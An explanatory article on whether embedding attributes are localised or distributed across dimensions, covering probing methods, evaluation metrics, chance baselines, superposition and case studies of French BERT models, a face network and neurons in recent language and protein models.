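# Distributed and localised encoding of attributes across embedding dimensions

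## What it means for an attribute to be concentrated or spread out

An embedding is a list of numbers that a machine-learning model uses to represent an input such as a word or a photograph. Each position in the list is a dimension, or coordinate. An attribute is a labelled property of the input, such as whether a word is plural or how old the person in a photograph is. An attribute is localised if a few dimensions are enough to recover it, and distributed if recovering it well takes many dimensions together.

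Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but four will do for an example. Suppose a tiny model stores four words like this:

| Word | Dim. 1 | Dim. 2 | Dim. 3 | Dim. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.9 | 0.1 | −1 | 0.4 |
| cats | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| idea | −0.6 | 0.7 | −1 | 0.2 |
| ideas | −0.6 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.2 |

The third dimension is −1 for the singular words and 1 for the plural ones, so the rule "plural if the third number is above zero" gets every word right. That rule is a simple probe, a classifier that predicts an attribute from all or part of an embedding. Probes are usually trained on labelled examples. Most multiply the number in each dimension by a weight, add the products and compare the total with a threshold. The weights define a direction in the space of embeddings, and the total shows how far along that direction an embedding lies.

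Here the weights 0, 0, 1, 0 are enough, so the direction runs along a single dimension. An attribute's direction often does not line up with one dimension in this way. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" gives a gender direction in a word embedding, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, see no reason to expect the embedding's stored dimensions to differ from any other directions.

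### From grandmother cells to artificial networks

Neuroscientists debated this question long before word embeddings existed. A grandmother cell is a hypothetical neuron that fires only for one complex and meaningful thing, such as one's grandmother. Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, traces the name to a tall tale that Jerry Lettvin told students at MIT around 1969. In the tale, a neurosurgeon finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother and removes them all from a patient, who can then think of mothers in general but not of his own. The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed much the same idea in 1967, calling the cells "gnostic" neurons. The rival view, ensemble coding, holds that one cell responds to wrinkles, another to white hair, and another to several different old women, and that only the pattern across all of them identifies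 the grandmother.

An attribute can be both localised and redundant. Lettvin's 18,000 cells are as specialised as cells can be, but because there are so many, losing one or two would do no harm.

Recordings from real brains give little support to the strict version of the idea. Gross and his colleagues found neurons in the temporal cortex of monkeys that fired selectively for faces and hands, but even the most selective face cells usually fired, more weakly, for other faces too. Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, discuss a neuron, one of 850 tested, that responded strongly to one face out of 27 and weakly to another. They object that nobody can show that a neuron responds to only one thing without testing it on everything. They also cite an estimate, from recordings in the human medial temporal lobe, that each neuron there may respond to 50 to 150 different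 objects. The same objection applies to embeddings, where a dimension may seem to encode only one attribute because nobody tested it for others.

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) is the classic statement of the distributed view. It defines a local representation as one in which each entity has its own computing element, and a distributed representation as one in which each entity is a pattern of activity over many elements and each element helps represent many entities. One of its arguments for distributed representations is that they support generalisation. If a network adjusts the connections of the chimpanzee pattern to learn that chimpanzees like onions, its predictions about gorillas also change because the two patterns overlap.

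The other part is a calculation about efficiency. Suppose *n* on-off units must record a position in a space with *k* coordinates. If each unit covers its own small zone, accuracy grows only as the *k*th root of *n*. If the zones are instead large and overlapping, with radius *r*, every position switches on many units. The code changes each time the position crosses the edge of a zone, so accuracy depends on the number of edges along a line, which is proportional to *n* × *r*^(*k*−1). With six coordinates, doubling the radius makes the code 2⁵ = 32 times as accurate, even though each unit alone is less precise. This "coarse coding" works only while few items are present at once, because crowded items switch on the same units and become hard to tell apart.

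Whether a representation is localist or distributed depends on what is being represented. Plaut and McClelland give the example of a reading model with one unit for each letter in each position. Those units are localist for letters but distributed for words, because each word activates several units and each unit is used for many words. Similarly, an embedding may have a single dimension for plural but no single dimension for topic.

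### Dimensions, directions and copies

Researchers who study artificial networks tend to conflate three quantities that can differ when they call an attribute "localised" or "distributed". The first is the number of dimensions a probe needs to recover the attribute. The second is the number of directions that carry it, meaning how many you would have to remove before no linear probe could do better than guessing. The third is the number of copies, meaning separate sets of dimensions that each suffice alone.

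Four small codes show how the answers differ. Let *n* be −1 for a singular word and 1 for a plural one, and let *a*, *b* and *c* be other properties of the word that are unrelated to *n* and can take any value. The last code is for a language such as Slovene, which has a dual form for exactly two things. In that code, *d* is 1 for dual words, *p* is 1 for plural words, and both are 0 for singular words.

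| Code | Embedding | Dimensions needed | Directions | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | (*n*, *a*, *b*, *c*) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed | (*n*+*a*+*b*+*c*, *n*+*a*−*b*−*c*, *n*−*a*+*b*−*c*, *n*−*a*−*b*+*c*) | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Duplicated | (*n*, *n*, *a*, *b*) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Three-valued | (*d*, *p*, *a*, *b*) | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Adding the four dimensions of the mixed code cancels *a*, *b* and *c* and leaves 4*n*, so a probe with equal weights is always right. Three dimensions are not enough. A singular word with *a* = 1, *b* = 1, *c* = −1 has the embedding (0, 0, 0, −4), and a plural word with the opposite values has (0, 0, 0, 4), so their first three numbers are identical. Similar pairs exist for every other choice of three. The attribute is therefore spread across as many dimensions as possible, even though it can be read from a single direction, as in the concentrated code.

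In the duplicated code, either of the first two dimensions is enough to tell singular from plural, yet a single direction, with weights 1, 1, 0, 0, accounts for the whole difference between them. The three-valued code needs two directions to distinguish singular, dual and plural. Removing the direction with weights 1, −1, 0, 0 gives dual and plural words the same encoding of number, but the encoding for singular words still differs.

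### Why no dimension has to belong to an attribute

In the mixed code, every dimension carries some information about *n*, but none encodes it alone. Each dimension's value is a small contribution from number plus larger or smaller contributions from everything else, so *n* can be read only by combining dimensions in a way that cancels the rest. Hinton and colleagues describe the same thing in terms of sets. Each unit in a distributed code stands for a set of items, and the active units together identify the one item that belongs to all their sets. If one unit responds to pets and another to things that bark, the two together can represent "dog" without a separate unit for it.

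A dimension or neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. A popular explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, which Elhage and colleagues define as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. They use "feature" loosely for the properties of inputs that networks represent; attributes are the features for which someone has labels. They trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was usually zero, networks of this type stored more features than they had dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap.

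Five features can share two dimensions if their directions are spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active with value 1, measuring along its own direction gives 1, along its two neighbours 0.31, and along the other two −0.81. If anything up to 0.31 is treated as zero, only the active feature remains. But if two features 144 degrees apart are active together, each measures 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 and is lost, while the inactive feature between them measures 0.62 and appears active. The scheme therefore works only if such features are rarely active together. Whatever the orientation of the two coordinate axes, each axis responds to at least four of the five features.

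Polysemantic dimensions do not prove superposition, though. The mixed code stores four properties in four dimensions, along directions at right angles to each other, so the properties do not interfere, yet every dimension is polysemantic. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this case, in which features are at right angles but do not line up with neurons, as one of three ways in which polysemanticity and superposition differ.

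Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, also distinguishes two kinds of code that are both called distributed, using an example of coloured shapes borrowed from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. Four colours and four shapes make sixteen possible objects. One code has a unit for each colour and each shape, eight in all, and represents each object with two of them. The other gives each object an arbitrary pattern across four on-off units. A linear probe can pick out every colour and shape from the first code, but it cannot pick out most of them from the second. Olah warns that a successful probe shows only that an attribute is recoverable, not that the model has a component for it. If a code has sixteen units, one per coloured shape, a linear probe can predict "red" perfectly by adding up the units for red objects, although no unit stands for red.

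Researchers disagree about how much superposition real networks contain. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that much of the theory assumes sparse, uncorrelated features. Attributes such as age and grey hair, however, are correlated. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known polysemantic neurons. He estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job (counting a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately). He argues that many apparent oddities grew out of that job. In his example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

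In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert neurons on each pass through a related model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed for each token (a word or piece of a word) rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

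These figures describe what a neuron does, or how many neurons a model needs for everything it does with a token, whereas localisation concerns how many dimensions are needed for one attribute. A neuron can have a single function and still share it with hundreds of others. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports a similar pattern. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, but making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons.

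### What depends on the answer

An auditor might test a company's face embeddings one dimension at a time to find out whether they reveal age. If age follows the mixed code, each dimension will show only a weak relationship to age and the embedding will seem safe, even though a sum of four numbers reveals age completely.

Deleting one dimension erases number from the concentrated code but leaves it recoverable from the duplicated one. In the mixed code, the deletion prevents exact recovery of number, but also of *a*, *b* and *c*. Subtracting the average of the four dimensions from each of them works much better there, because it removes the one direction that carries number and leaves the other three properties fully recoverable. If a test fails to find an attribute after deletion, the attribute may still be present. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026),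 Shone and Dunlap report that most of the "unlearning" methods they tried appeared to hide hazardous knowledge in a model rather than remove it.

For compression, the number of copies of an attribute matters most. Dropping two dimensions at random from a four-dimensional embedding loses the number attribute half the time under the concentrated code and one time in six under the duplicated code. Under the mixed code, the attribute can never be recovered exactly.

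Localisation would be most useful for monitoring, because watching a few units takes little compute and little or no training. Shone and Dunlap tried using single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

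## Testing each dimension with its own classifier

The most direct way to find out whether an attribute sits in a few dimensions is to give every dimension its own probe. For a yes/no attribute such as plural, the procedure has five steps:

1. Split the labelled inputs into a training set and a test set.
2. Take one dimension and use the training set to choose a threshold and a polarity, meaning whether values above or below the threshold count as "plural".
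3. Apply that rule to the test set and score it.
4. Do the same for every other dimension.
5. Sort the scores from highest to lowest, noting which dimension each came from. This is the attribute's per-dimension profile.

A common threshold is the midpoint between the average values for plural and singular words. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) instead scores each dimension by its sign alone. For the four-word embedding of "cat", "cats", "idea" and "ideas", the profile is 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, because only the third dimension differs between a noun and its plural.

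Splitting data into training and test sets needs care when inputs come in groups. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained probes on pairs of near-identical prompts with opposite labels. When the two members of a pair could land in different sets, accuracy at one layer was 0.244, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, because test prompts closely resembled training prompts with the opposite label. Keeping each pair in the same set gave 0.56. When a dataset has several photographs of each person, splitting them across the two sets usually inflates accuracy instead, because a probe can use faces it saw in training.

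### Recall, precision and the alternatives

Suppose the test set has 1,000 words, of which 100 are plural. One dimension's rule marks 80 of the plural words and 90 of the 900 singular words as plural.

| Measure | What it is | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | share of plural words marked plural | 80/100 = 0.80 |
| False-positive rate | share of singular words marked plural | 90/900 = 0.10 |
| Specificity | share of singular words not marked | 810/900 = 0.90 |
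| Precision | share of marked words that are plural | 80/170 = 0.47 |
| Accuracy | share of all words classified correctly | 890/1,000 = 0.89 |
| Balanced accuracy | average of recall and specificity | 0.85 |

Recall alone is misleading because a rule that marks every word as plural has a recall of 1 without using the embedding. Accuracy is also misleading here because a rule that marks no words as plural is right for 900 of the 1,000 words. Its accuracy of 0.90 is higher than the 0.89 of a dimension that does encode grammatical number.

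Both of these empty rules have a balanced accuracy of 0.5. Specificity is 1 minus the false-positive rate, so balanced accuracy equals (1 + recall − false-positive rate)/2. A rule unrelated to the attribute marks, on average, the same share of plural words as of singular words. Its recall then equals its false-positive rate, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5 however many words it marks.

Another fix is to hold the false-positive rate constant. The tester sets each dimension's threshold so that, say, 5% of singular words are classified as plural, and then compares recall across dimensions. This suits monitoring systems that must keep false alarms low.

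The area under the curve (AUC) can be computed without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen plural word has a higher value than a randomly chosen singular one, with ties counting half. If two plural words have the values 3 and 5 and two singular words have 1 and 4, the plural word is higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. The curve in the name plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 0.1 means that the dimension is a good classifier with the polarity reversed. If a rule outputs only yes or no, its AUC equals its balanced accuracy.

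AUC does not depend on how common the attribute is. *Decodable but Not Accessible* (2026) prefers it to accuracy for that reason when testing whether embeddings of skin-lesion images reveal which of two collections an image came from. One collection is 2.2 times as large as the other. Precision varies with how common the attribute is, which matters a great deal for rare attributes.

### Attributes with more than two values

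For an attribute with *k* values, the usual score is the macro-average, which is the unweighted mean of the recalls for each value. Balanced accuracy is the case *k* = 2. Chance is 1/*k*, because a probe that ignores its input gives each answer at a rate that doesn't depend on the true value, so its *k* recalls add up to 1.

In a language with singular, dual and plural, a dimension might be 1 for dual words and 0 for all others. The best probe on this dimension alone predicts "dual" at 1 and always predicts the same class, say "singular", at 0. Its recall is 1 for dual, 1 for singular and 0 for plural, which gives a macro-average of 2/3.

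Suppose that 70% of words are singular, 28% plural and 2% dual. A classifier that always answers "singular" is right 70% of the time. Using the dimension to identify every dual word raises accuracy only to 72%, but doubles macro-averaged recall from 1/3 to 2/3. The recalls for each value are more useful still, because they show that the dimension distinguishes dual words from the rest but doesn't separate singular from plural.

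### The same information in 768 dimensions or in ten

Two invented embeddings, A and B, have 768 dimensions each. In A, every dimension carries a little information about the attribute. Each dimension's values form a bell curve for inputs that have the attribute and another, equally wide, for inputs that lack it, and the centres of the two curves are 0.3 standard deviations apart. In B, the centres are 2.63 standard deviations apart in ten dimensions, and the other 758 carry no information about the attribute. Within each class, all dimensions vary independently.

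If *d* is the separation and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, recall at the midpoint threshold is Φ(*d*/2). A false-positive rate of 5% requires a threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the average for inputs without the attribute, which gives a recall of Φ(*d* − 1.645). The AUC is Φ(*d*/√2).

| | One dimension of A | One informative dimension of B | All dimensions of A, or all of B |
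|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | 0.3 | 2.63 | 8.3 |
| Recall at the midpoint | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.99998 |
| False-positive rate at the midpoint | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.00002 |
| Recall at 5% false positives | 0.09 | 0.84 | almost 1 |
| AUC | 0.58 | 0.97 | almost 1 |

The last column is the same for both embeddings. Because the noise is independent across dimensions, summing *n* equally informative dimensions multiplies the gap between the classes by *n* but the spread within each class by only √*n*. For A, the gap is 768 × 0.3 = 230 and the spread is √768 = 27.7, a ratio of 8.3. For B, the ten informative dimensions give a gap of 26.3 and a spread of 3.16, which is the same ratio. A probe on the whole embedding would therefore separate the classes equally well in A and B, even though A's profile is a long plateau just above chance and B's is ten high scores followed by a drop to 0.5.

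As with the mixed code, weak scores for every dimension are not evidence that the attribute is missing. Even if every dimension scored exactly 0.5, the embedding could still encode the attribute, because some attributes can be read only from a combination of dimensions.

Even a dimension with a high AUC can produce mostly false alarms when the attribute is rare. Suppose 1% of inputs have the attribute, and someone uses one of B's good dimensions, with an AUC of 0.97, to monitor 10,000 inputs at the 5% threshold. It detects 84 of the 100 real cases but also flags 495 of the other 9,900 inputs. Precision is therefore about 14%, which means about six out of seven alarms are false.

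The profile also doesn't show how the ten dimensions relate to each other. If they were exact copies, each would still score 0.91 at the midpoint, and so would all ten together. Finding out how they relate requires testing sets of dimensions together.

### The best of many useless dimensions

A sorted profile always has a highest score, even when no dimension is related to the attribute. Suppose that 50 test inputs have the attribute, a great many lack it, and an embedding has 2,560 independent, uninformative dimensions. Each dimension's rule, with its threshold at the median, marks about half of all inputs. The number of positives it marks varies like the number of heads in 50 coin tosses, with a standard deviation of 3.5, which is 0.07 in recall and 0.035 in balanced accuracy.

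One useless dimension will therefore probably score close to 0.5, but the best of 2,560 will score well above it. If the tester may also pick the better polarity for each dimension, the best one typically marks about 38 of the 50 positives and has a balanced accuracy of about 0.63. Fixing the polarities on separate training data lowers this only to about 0.62, because the tester still picks the largest of 2,560 test scores. Scoring the chosen dimension again on a third set of data would bring its accuracy back to about 0.5. With 5,000 positives instead of 50, the best useless dimension would reach only about 0.51.

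The same noise can hide real information. With 50 positives and the polarities fixed in advance, the best of 768 useless dimensions would score about 0.61, and more than nine in ten of embedding A's dimensions would score below that, even though all of them are informative. The profile's average is much better evidence here, because it would be about 0.56 for A and 0.50 for useless dimensions, and would vary by chance by only about 0.001 if the 768 dimensions were independent.

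Real dimensions are correlated, so researchers usually estimate the effect of chance from the data. In a shuffled-label baseline, they shuffle the labels among the inputs, repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of the best dimension, and record that dimension's score. After a thousand shuffles, they can see how often a shuffled score matches or beats the best score from the real labels. If inputs come in groups, such as photographs of the same person, they have to shuffle labels between groups rather than between single inputs.

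A random-set baseline instead draws a random set of inputs, as large as the set that has the attribute, and treats it as a fake attribute. For one yes/no attribute, this is equivalent to shuffling. But the tester can also make the fake attribute resemble a real one, for example by choosing words at random and including every occurrence of each, rather than choosing individual occurrences at random.

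Beating shuffled labels shows that a dimension is related to the attribute, but not that it is more closely related than an arbitrary direction would be. Yen compared 108 statements in which the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had corrected a falsified year with 62 in which it had copied the error. For groups of this size, sampling noise alone would put 95% of AUCs between roughly 0.41 and 0.59. For random directions in the model's last layer, the range was 0.09 to 0.91. Arbitrary directions therefore did separate the two groups, perhaps because the groups differed along directions in which the activations vary a lot, though Yen did not test that explanation.

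Yen's own probe, trained on different data, scored above the shuffled-label range at four of 21 layers on this comparison, but above the random-direction range at only one. A stored dimension is one direction among many, so it should also be compared with random directions. If they do as well as the best dimension, the attribute is easy to read but not localised.

Another check is to run the test on an untrained copy of the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that probing, among other methods, can give plausible-looking results on networks with random weights. Such a network still passes on a good deal of information about its input, so a high score there reflects the input and the architecture rather than training.

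### Number, gender and part of speech in French

In *What do BERT word embeddings learn about the French language?* (2024), Goliakova and Langlois looked for grammatical attributes in ten models of the BERT type, an early family of language models. They fed each model single words and used its last layer as the embedding.

The researchers screened each dimension using statistical tests of whether its values depend on the attribute and measures of how strongly they correlate with it. They also ranked dimensions by their weights in linear probes. These methods gave 27 subsets of dimensions, which they compared with the full embedding. To classify a word, they took the median value of each class in every dimension and chose the class whose medians were nearer to the word's values. With a single dimension, this is the same as setting a threshold halfway between the two medians. They split the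 data five ways, kept the subset with the highest test accuracy each time, and called a dimension "stable" if it was in the winning subset all five times.

They then trained ordinary classifiers on the stable dimensions alone. The table gives some of the results for logistic regression, a standard linear probe.

| Model | Attribute | Stable dimensions | Accuracy with these | Accuracy with all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
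| FlauBERT-small | number of nouns | 213 of 512 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| FlauBERT-large | number of nouns | 107 of 1,024 | 0.972 | 0.982 |
| FlauBERT-large | gender of nouns | 203 of 1,024 | 0.921 | 0.935 |
| FlauBERT-small | verb or not | 24 of 512 | 0.835 | 0.973 |
| FlauBERT-base (cased) | number of adjectives | 4 of 768 | 0.693 | 0.822 |
| XLM-R-base | number of adjectives | 1 of 768 | 0.523 | 0.660 |

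In FlauBERT-large, about a tenth of the dimensions hold nearly all the readable information about the grammatical number of nouns, so number is encoded in more than a few dimensions but not evenly across all of them. When only a handful of dimensions were stable, using only those lost much of the accuracy.

The last row is the closest the study comes to finding an attribute encoded in a single dimension, but the evidence is weak. The median rule scored 0.628 on dimension 467 of XLM-R-base, about as well as the best subsets for that model. Five other types of classifier scored only 0.50 to 0.53 on the same dimension.

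The method also overstates how well small subsets perform. Choosing the best of 28 options by test accuracy inflates that option's score, and one of the screening tests passes 1% of useless dimensions, or about eight in an embedding of 768. The median rule weights every dimension equally, so useless dimensions add noise. Logistic regression can give them little weight, and it often did better with the full embedding. This is evidence against Goliakova and Langlois's conclusion that subsets encode the attributes better than whole embeddings do.

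Two other results depend on how the study set up its comparisons. Some dimensions were stable for both "noun" and "verb", but every word in the data was a noun, an adjective or a verb, so a dimension that identifies verbs also helps to identify nouns by ruling verbs out. The multilingual models had few stable dimensions, but they were also tested on far fewer words, with 895 adjectives for XLM-R against 6,504 for the cased FlauBERT models. Sample size does not explain all the differences between models, because FlauBERT-small had 213 stable dimensions for number and the cased FlauBERT-base had 22, although both were tested on the same 12,807 nouns.

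### Identity, gender and viewpoint in a face network

In *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020) studied a network that represents a face with 512 numbers. They used about 22,000 photographs of 3,531 people. They measured what share of each dimension's variation an attribute accounts for, using analysis of variance rather than a classifier trained on each dimension.

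| Attribute | Dimensions that passed the test | Average share of variation | Highest share | Result with all 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 100% | 69.1% | 76.1% | AUC of almost 1 |
| Gender | 71.5% | 0.45% | 4.1% | 91.1% correct |
| Viewpoint | 54.7% | 0.20% | 1.8% | average error 7.35° |

Gender in this network is a real example of an attribute that can be classified accurately from all the dimensions together, even though each one separates the sexes only weakly. About 43% of the photographs show women, so a share of 0.45% corresponds to a separation of about 0.14 standard deviations, less than half the 0.3 in embedding A. A midpoint threshold on such a dimension would have a balanced accuracy of about 0.53, and even the best dimension, at 4.1%, would reach only about 0.58. If the 512 dimensions were independent, adding them up would give a separation of 3.1 standard deviations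 and an accuracy of about 94%, close to the 91.1% that Parde and colleagues measured.

They argue that 71.5% is meaningful because only about 5% of dimensions would pass by chance. But they had already divided their threshold by 512 to allow for the number of tests, so far fewer than one dimension should pass by chance if every photograph were independent evidence. The photographs are not independent, because each person contributes about six, with the same gender and similar values. A rough correction, assuming equal numbers of photographs per person, puts the chance rate back at around 6%. The observed 71.5% is still much higher, so their conclusion holds.

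The viewpoint test can miss dimensions that distinguish left from right, because it grouped photographs by their angle from a frontal view and ignored which way the face was turned. If a dimension's value rises steadily from left profile to right profile, the left and right values could average out within each group. The dimension could then fail the test, even though the regression that predicted viewpoint from all 512 dimensions could use it.

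Identity is different from both. Random sets of 16 dimensions gave an AUC of 0.95 for telling whether two photographs show the same person, sets of four gave 0.80, and sets of two gave 0.72. Parde and colleagues call the dimensions non-redundant because their values are nearly uncorrelated. But uncorrelated dimensions can still replace each other, and in that sense identity is very redundant. The 512 dimensions can be divided into 32 separate sets of 16, any of which identifies people well.

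Someone who recorded from single units of this network, as neuroscientists do with brain cells, would wrongly conclude that the units respond to identity but not to gender or viewpoint. The profile shows that identity changes each unit's response so much that the small changes due to gender and viewpoint are hard to see.

### Single neurons in current models

Studies from 2026 have found single neurons in large models that score far higher than any dimension of the French or face embeddings. Most of these studies test neurons inside the model's layers rather than dimensions of its final embedding.

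Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. For each possible last digit of the sum, they found at least one neuron that separated sums ending in that digit from the rest with an AUC above 0.9. The highest AUC was 0.999, for sums ending in 1. They also tested attributes that should be of no use to the model, such as the remainder when the sum is divided by 3 or 7, and the AUCs were between 0.4 and 0.6. This control is more demanding than shuffled labels, because these remainders are just as regular as last digits.

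Arora and colleagues computed AUC on each neuron's attribution, an estimate of how much it contributed to the model's answer, rather than on its raw value. A high score shows that a neuron matters mainly when the sum ends in a certain digit, but the neuron's raw value might predict that digit less accurately. Several neurons contribute for most digits, so a top score of 0.999 does not mean that the digit depends on one neuron.

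Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, scored neurons in two models of protein sequences, ESM-3 and ESM-C. They matched each of the neurons that mattered most for recognising repeated segments (3,394 in ESM-3, or 1.7% of the total) with the attribute for which it had the highest AUC. The attributes included each of the 20 amino acids and more than a hundred groups of similar ones. One ESM-3 neuron had an AUC of 0.997 for the two amino acids that tend to break up protein helices. Some neurons activated strongly positively for one amino acid and strongly negatively for another, so the same neuron can be near the top of two profiles with opposite polarities.

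Picking the best of so many attributes inflates the scores, just as picking the best of many dimensions does. Pomerants and colleagues therefore repeated the matching with random sets of positions in the sequences, and almost all the neurons did far better on the real attributes. But a random set of positions mixes all 20 amino acids, whereas each real group includes every position occupied by a few of them. A neuron that responds to only one amino acid would therefore easily score higher on a real group containing it than on random positions. Random groups of amino acids would be a fairer test of whether the biochemical groupings matter.

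It is also unsurprising that a neuron can identify an amino acid, since the model receives the amino acid at each position as input. One ESM-C neuron reached an AUC of 0.92 for identifying whether a position belongs to a repeated segment, which is more informative because the model has to infer this from the rest of the sequence.

For each of five personality traits, Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, ranked the neurons of Llama 3 8B by how well they distinguish questionnaire statements about that trait from the other statements, and kept the top 1,000. They scored each neuron by average precision, which is high when the statements about the trait come first in the neuron's ranking. The questionnaire has only 60 statements, 12 per trait, while the model has about 459,000 of these neurons. Even if every neuron's ranking were random, the best thousand would have AUCs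 above roughly 0.77. A list of top neurons is therefore weak evidence unless their scores clearly exceed those obtained with shuffled labels.

Harada and Hamada also found that the sets of top neurons for different traits overlap much less than chance would predict, and took this as a sign that each trait has its own neurons. Part of that result follows from the scoring, because a neuron that has its highest values on the 12 statements about extraversion cannot also have its highest values on the 12 about agreeableness.

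AlphaEarth is a model that represents each patch of land with a 64-dimensional embedding of satellite data. *What on Earth is AlphaEarth?* (2026) reports that most of the dimensions specialise in a single type of land cover, while *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (2026) reports that no one or two dimensions separate cropland from other land and that the signal is spread across all 64. Both findings can be right, because a dimension may be useful mainly for one type of land even if identifying that type takes many dimensions. A list of specialised dimensions therefore does not show how many of them an attribute requires.

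## Finding how many dimensions are enough

Researchers test sets of dimensions together to find out how many an attribute requires. For each size *k*, they look for the *k* dimensions from which a probe best predicts the attribute on held-out data, and plot the best score against *k*. The attribute is localised if the curve levels off after a few dimensions, and distributed if it keeps rising for hundreds. A probe on the whole embedding does not distinguish the two cases, as the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also notes.

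### Why nobody tests every set

An embedding with 768 dimensions has 294,528 pairs of dimensions, about 75 million sets of three and about 2 × 10²² sets of ten. In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) note that the general problem of choosing the best set is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly.

The usual shortcut is greedy search. The researcher tests each of the 768 dimensions alone and keeps the best, then tests that one with each of the other 767 and keeps the best partner, and so on. Each test requires training a new probe, so choosing 50 dimensions takes 768 + 767 + … + 719 = 37,175 trainings. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues round this up to 38,400 (50 × 768) and consider that many trainings impractical for neural-network probes, since they cover only one attribute.

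Greedy search can also miss the best set. In the four-dimensional embedding below, *n* is again −1 for singular words and 1 for plural ones, and *e* and *f* are independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.

| Dimension | Value | Accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *n* + *e* | 84% |
| 2 | *n* + *e* (a copy of dimension 1) | 84% |
| 3 | 0.8*n* + *f* | 79% |
| 4 | *e* | 50% |

Subtracting dimension 4 from dimension 1 leaves exactly *n*, so the two give a perfect score, even though dimension 4 is useless alone. Dimensions 1 and 3 reach 90%, while dimensions 1 and 2 stay at 84%. Greedy search succeeds here because it starts with one of the two copies and then adds dimension 4. But if dimension 3 were 1.2*n* + *f*, it would be the best single dimension, at 88%. Greedy search would start there, add a copy to reach 94%, and then need dimension 4 as a third, even though dimensions 1 and 4 are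 enough.

### Ranking dimensions by probe weights

Ranking all the dimensions once and testing only the top *k* takes less computation. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) trained a single linear probe on all the dimensions and ranked the dimensions by the absolute size of their weights. During training, they penalised both the sum of the absolute weights (an L1 penalty) and the sum of the squared weights (an L2 penalty).

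L1 and L2 penalties affect copied dimensions differently. In the example, without dimension 2, which is a copy of dimension 1, a probe might give dimensions 1 and 3 weights of 1 and 0.8. With the copy included, an L2 penalty is smallest when dimensions 1 and 2 share their weight equally, because 0.5² + 0.5² is less than 1². Each then gets 0.5, so dimension 3 ranks first although it is the weakest of the three. An L1 penalty is the same however exact copies split the weight, but if one copy is slightly better, it usually gets all the weight and the other looks irrelevant. Dalvi and colleagues combined the penalties so that their ranking would include both single neurons and correlated groups.

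A probe's weights also depend on the scale of each dimension's values. If all the values in one dimension were ten times as large, a probe making the same predictions would give it a tenth of the weight.

Dalvi and colleagues studied translation and language models of a type that transformers have since replaced. They tested their neuron rankings in two ways. First, they kept the trained probe and set all but the chosen neurons to zero. Second, they trained a new probe on the chosen neurons alone. The table shows the accuracy for English parts of speech in a translation model with about 2,000 neurons.

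| Neurons kept | Original probe, others set to zero | New probe |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| Top 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% |
| Top 20% | 84.1% | 91.2% |
| Bottom 20% | 21.5% | 87.2% |

With a new probe, the lowest-ranked fifth of neurons comes within four points of the top fifth, so a small set can be sufficient for an attribute without being the only place a probe can read it. Zeroing makes the lowest-ranked neurons look worthless because the original probe's weights work only when all the neurons are present.

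Chance is too weak a baseline for these accuracies. Giving each word its most frequent tag, without using the model, is right 91.6% of the time. The whole embedding scores only two points higher, and every smaller set in the table scores lower. A probe that only recognised common words could get most of these scores.

To compare attributes, Dalvi and colleagues counted how many of the top neurons it takes to make up a quarter of a tag's total weight. Months of the year needed only a couple, and the end-of-sentence marker fewer than ten, whereas nouns, verbs and adjectives each needed several dozen. Category size probably explains part of this difference. There are only twelve months, so one neuron that responds to those twelve words can identify the whole class.

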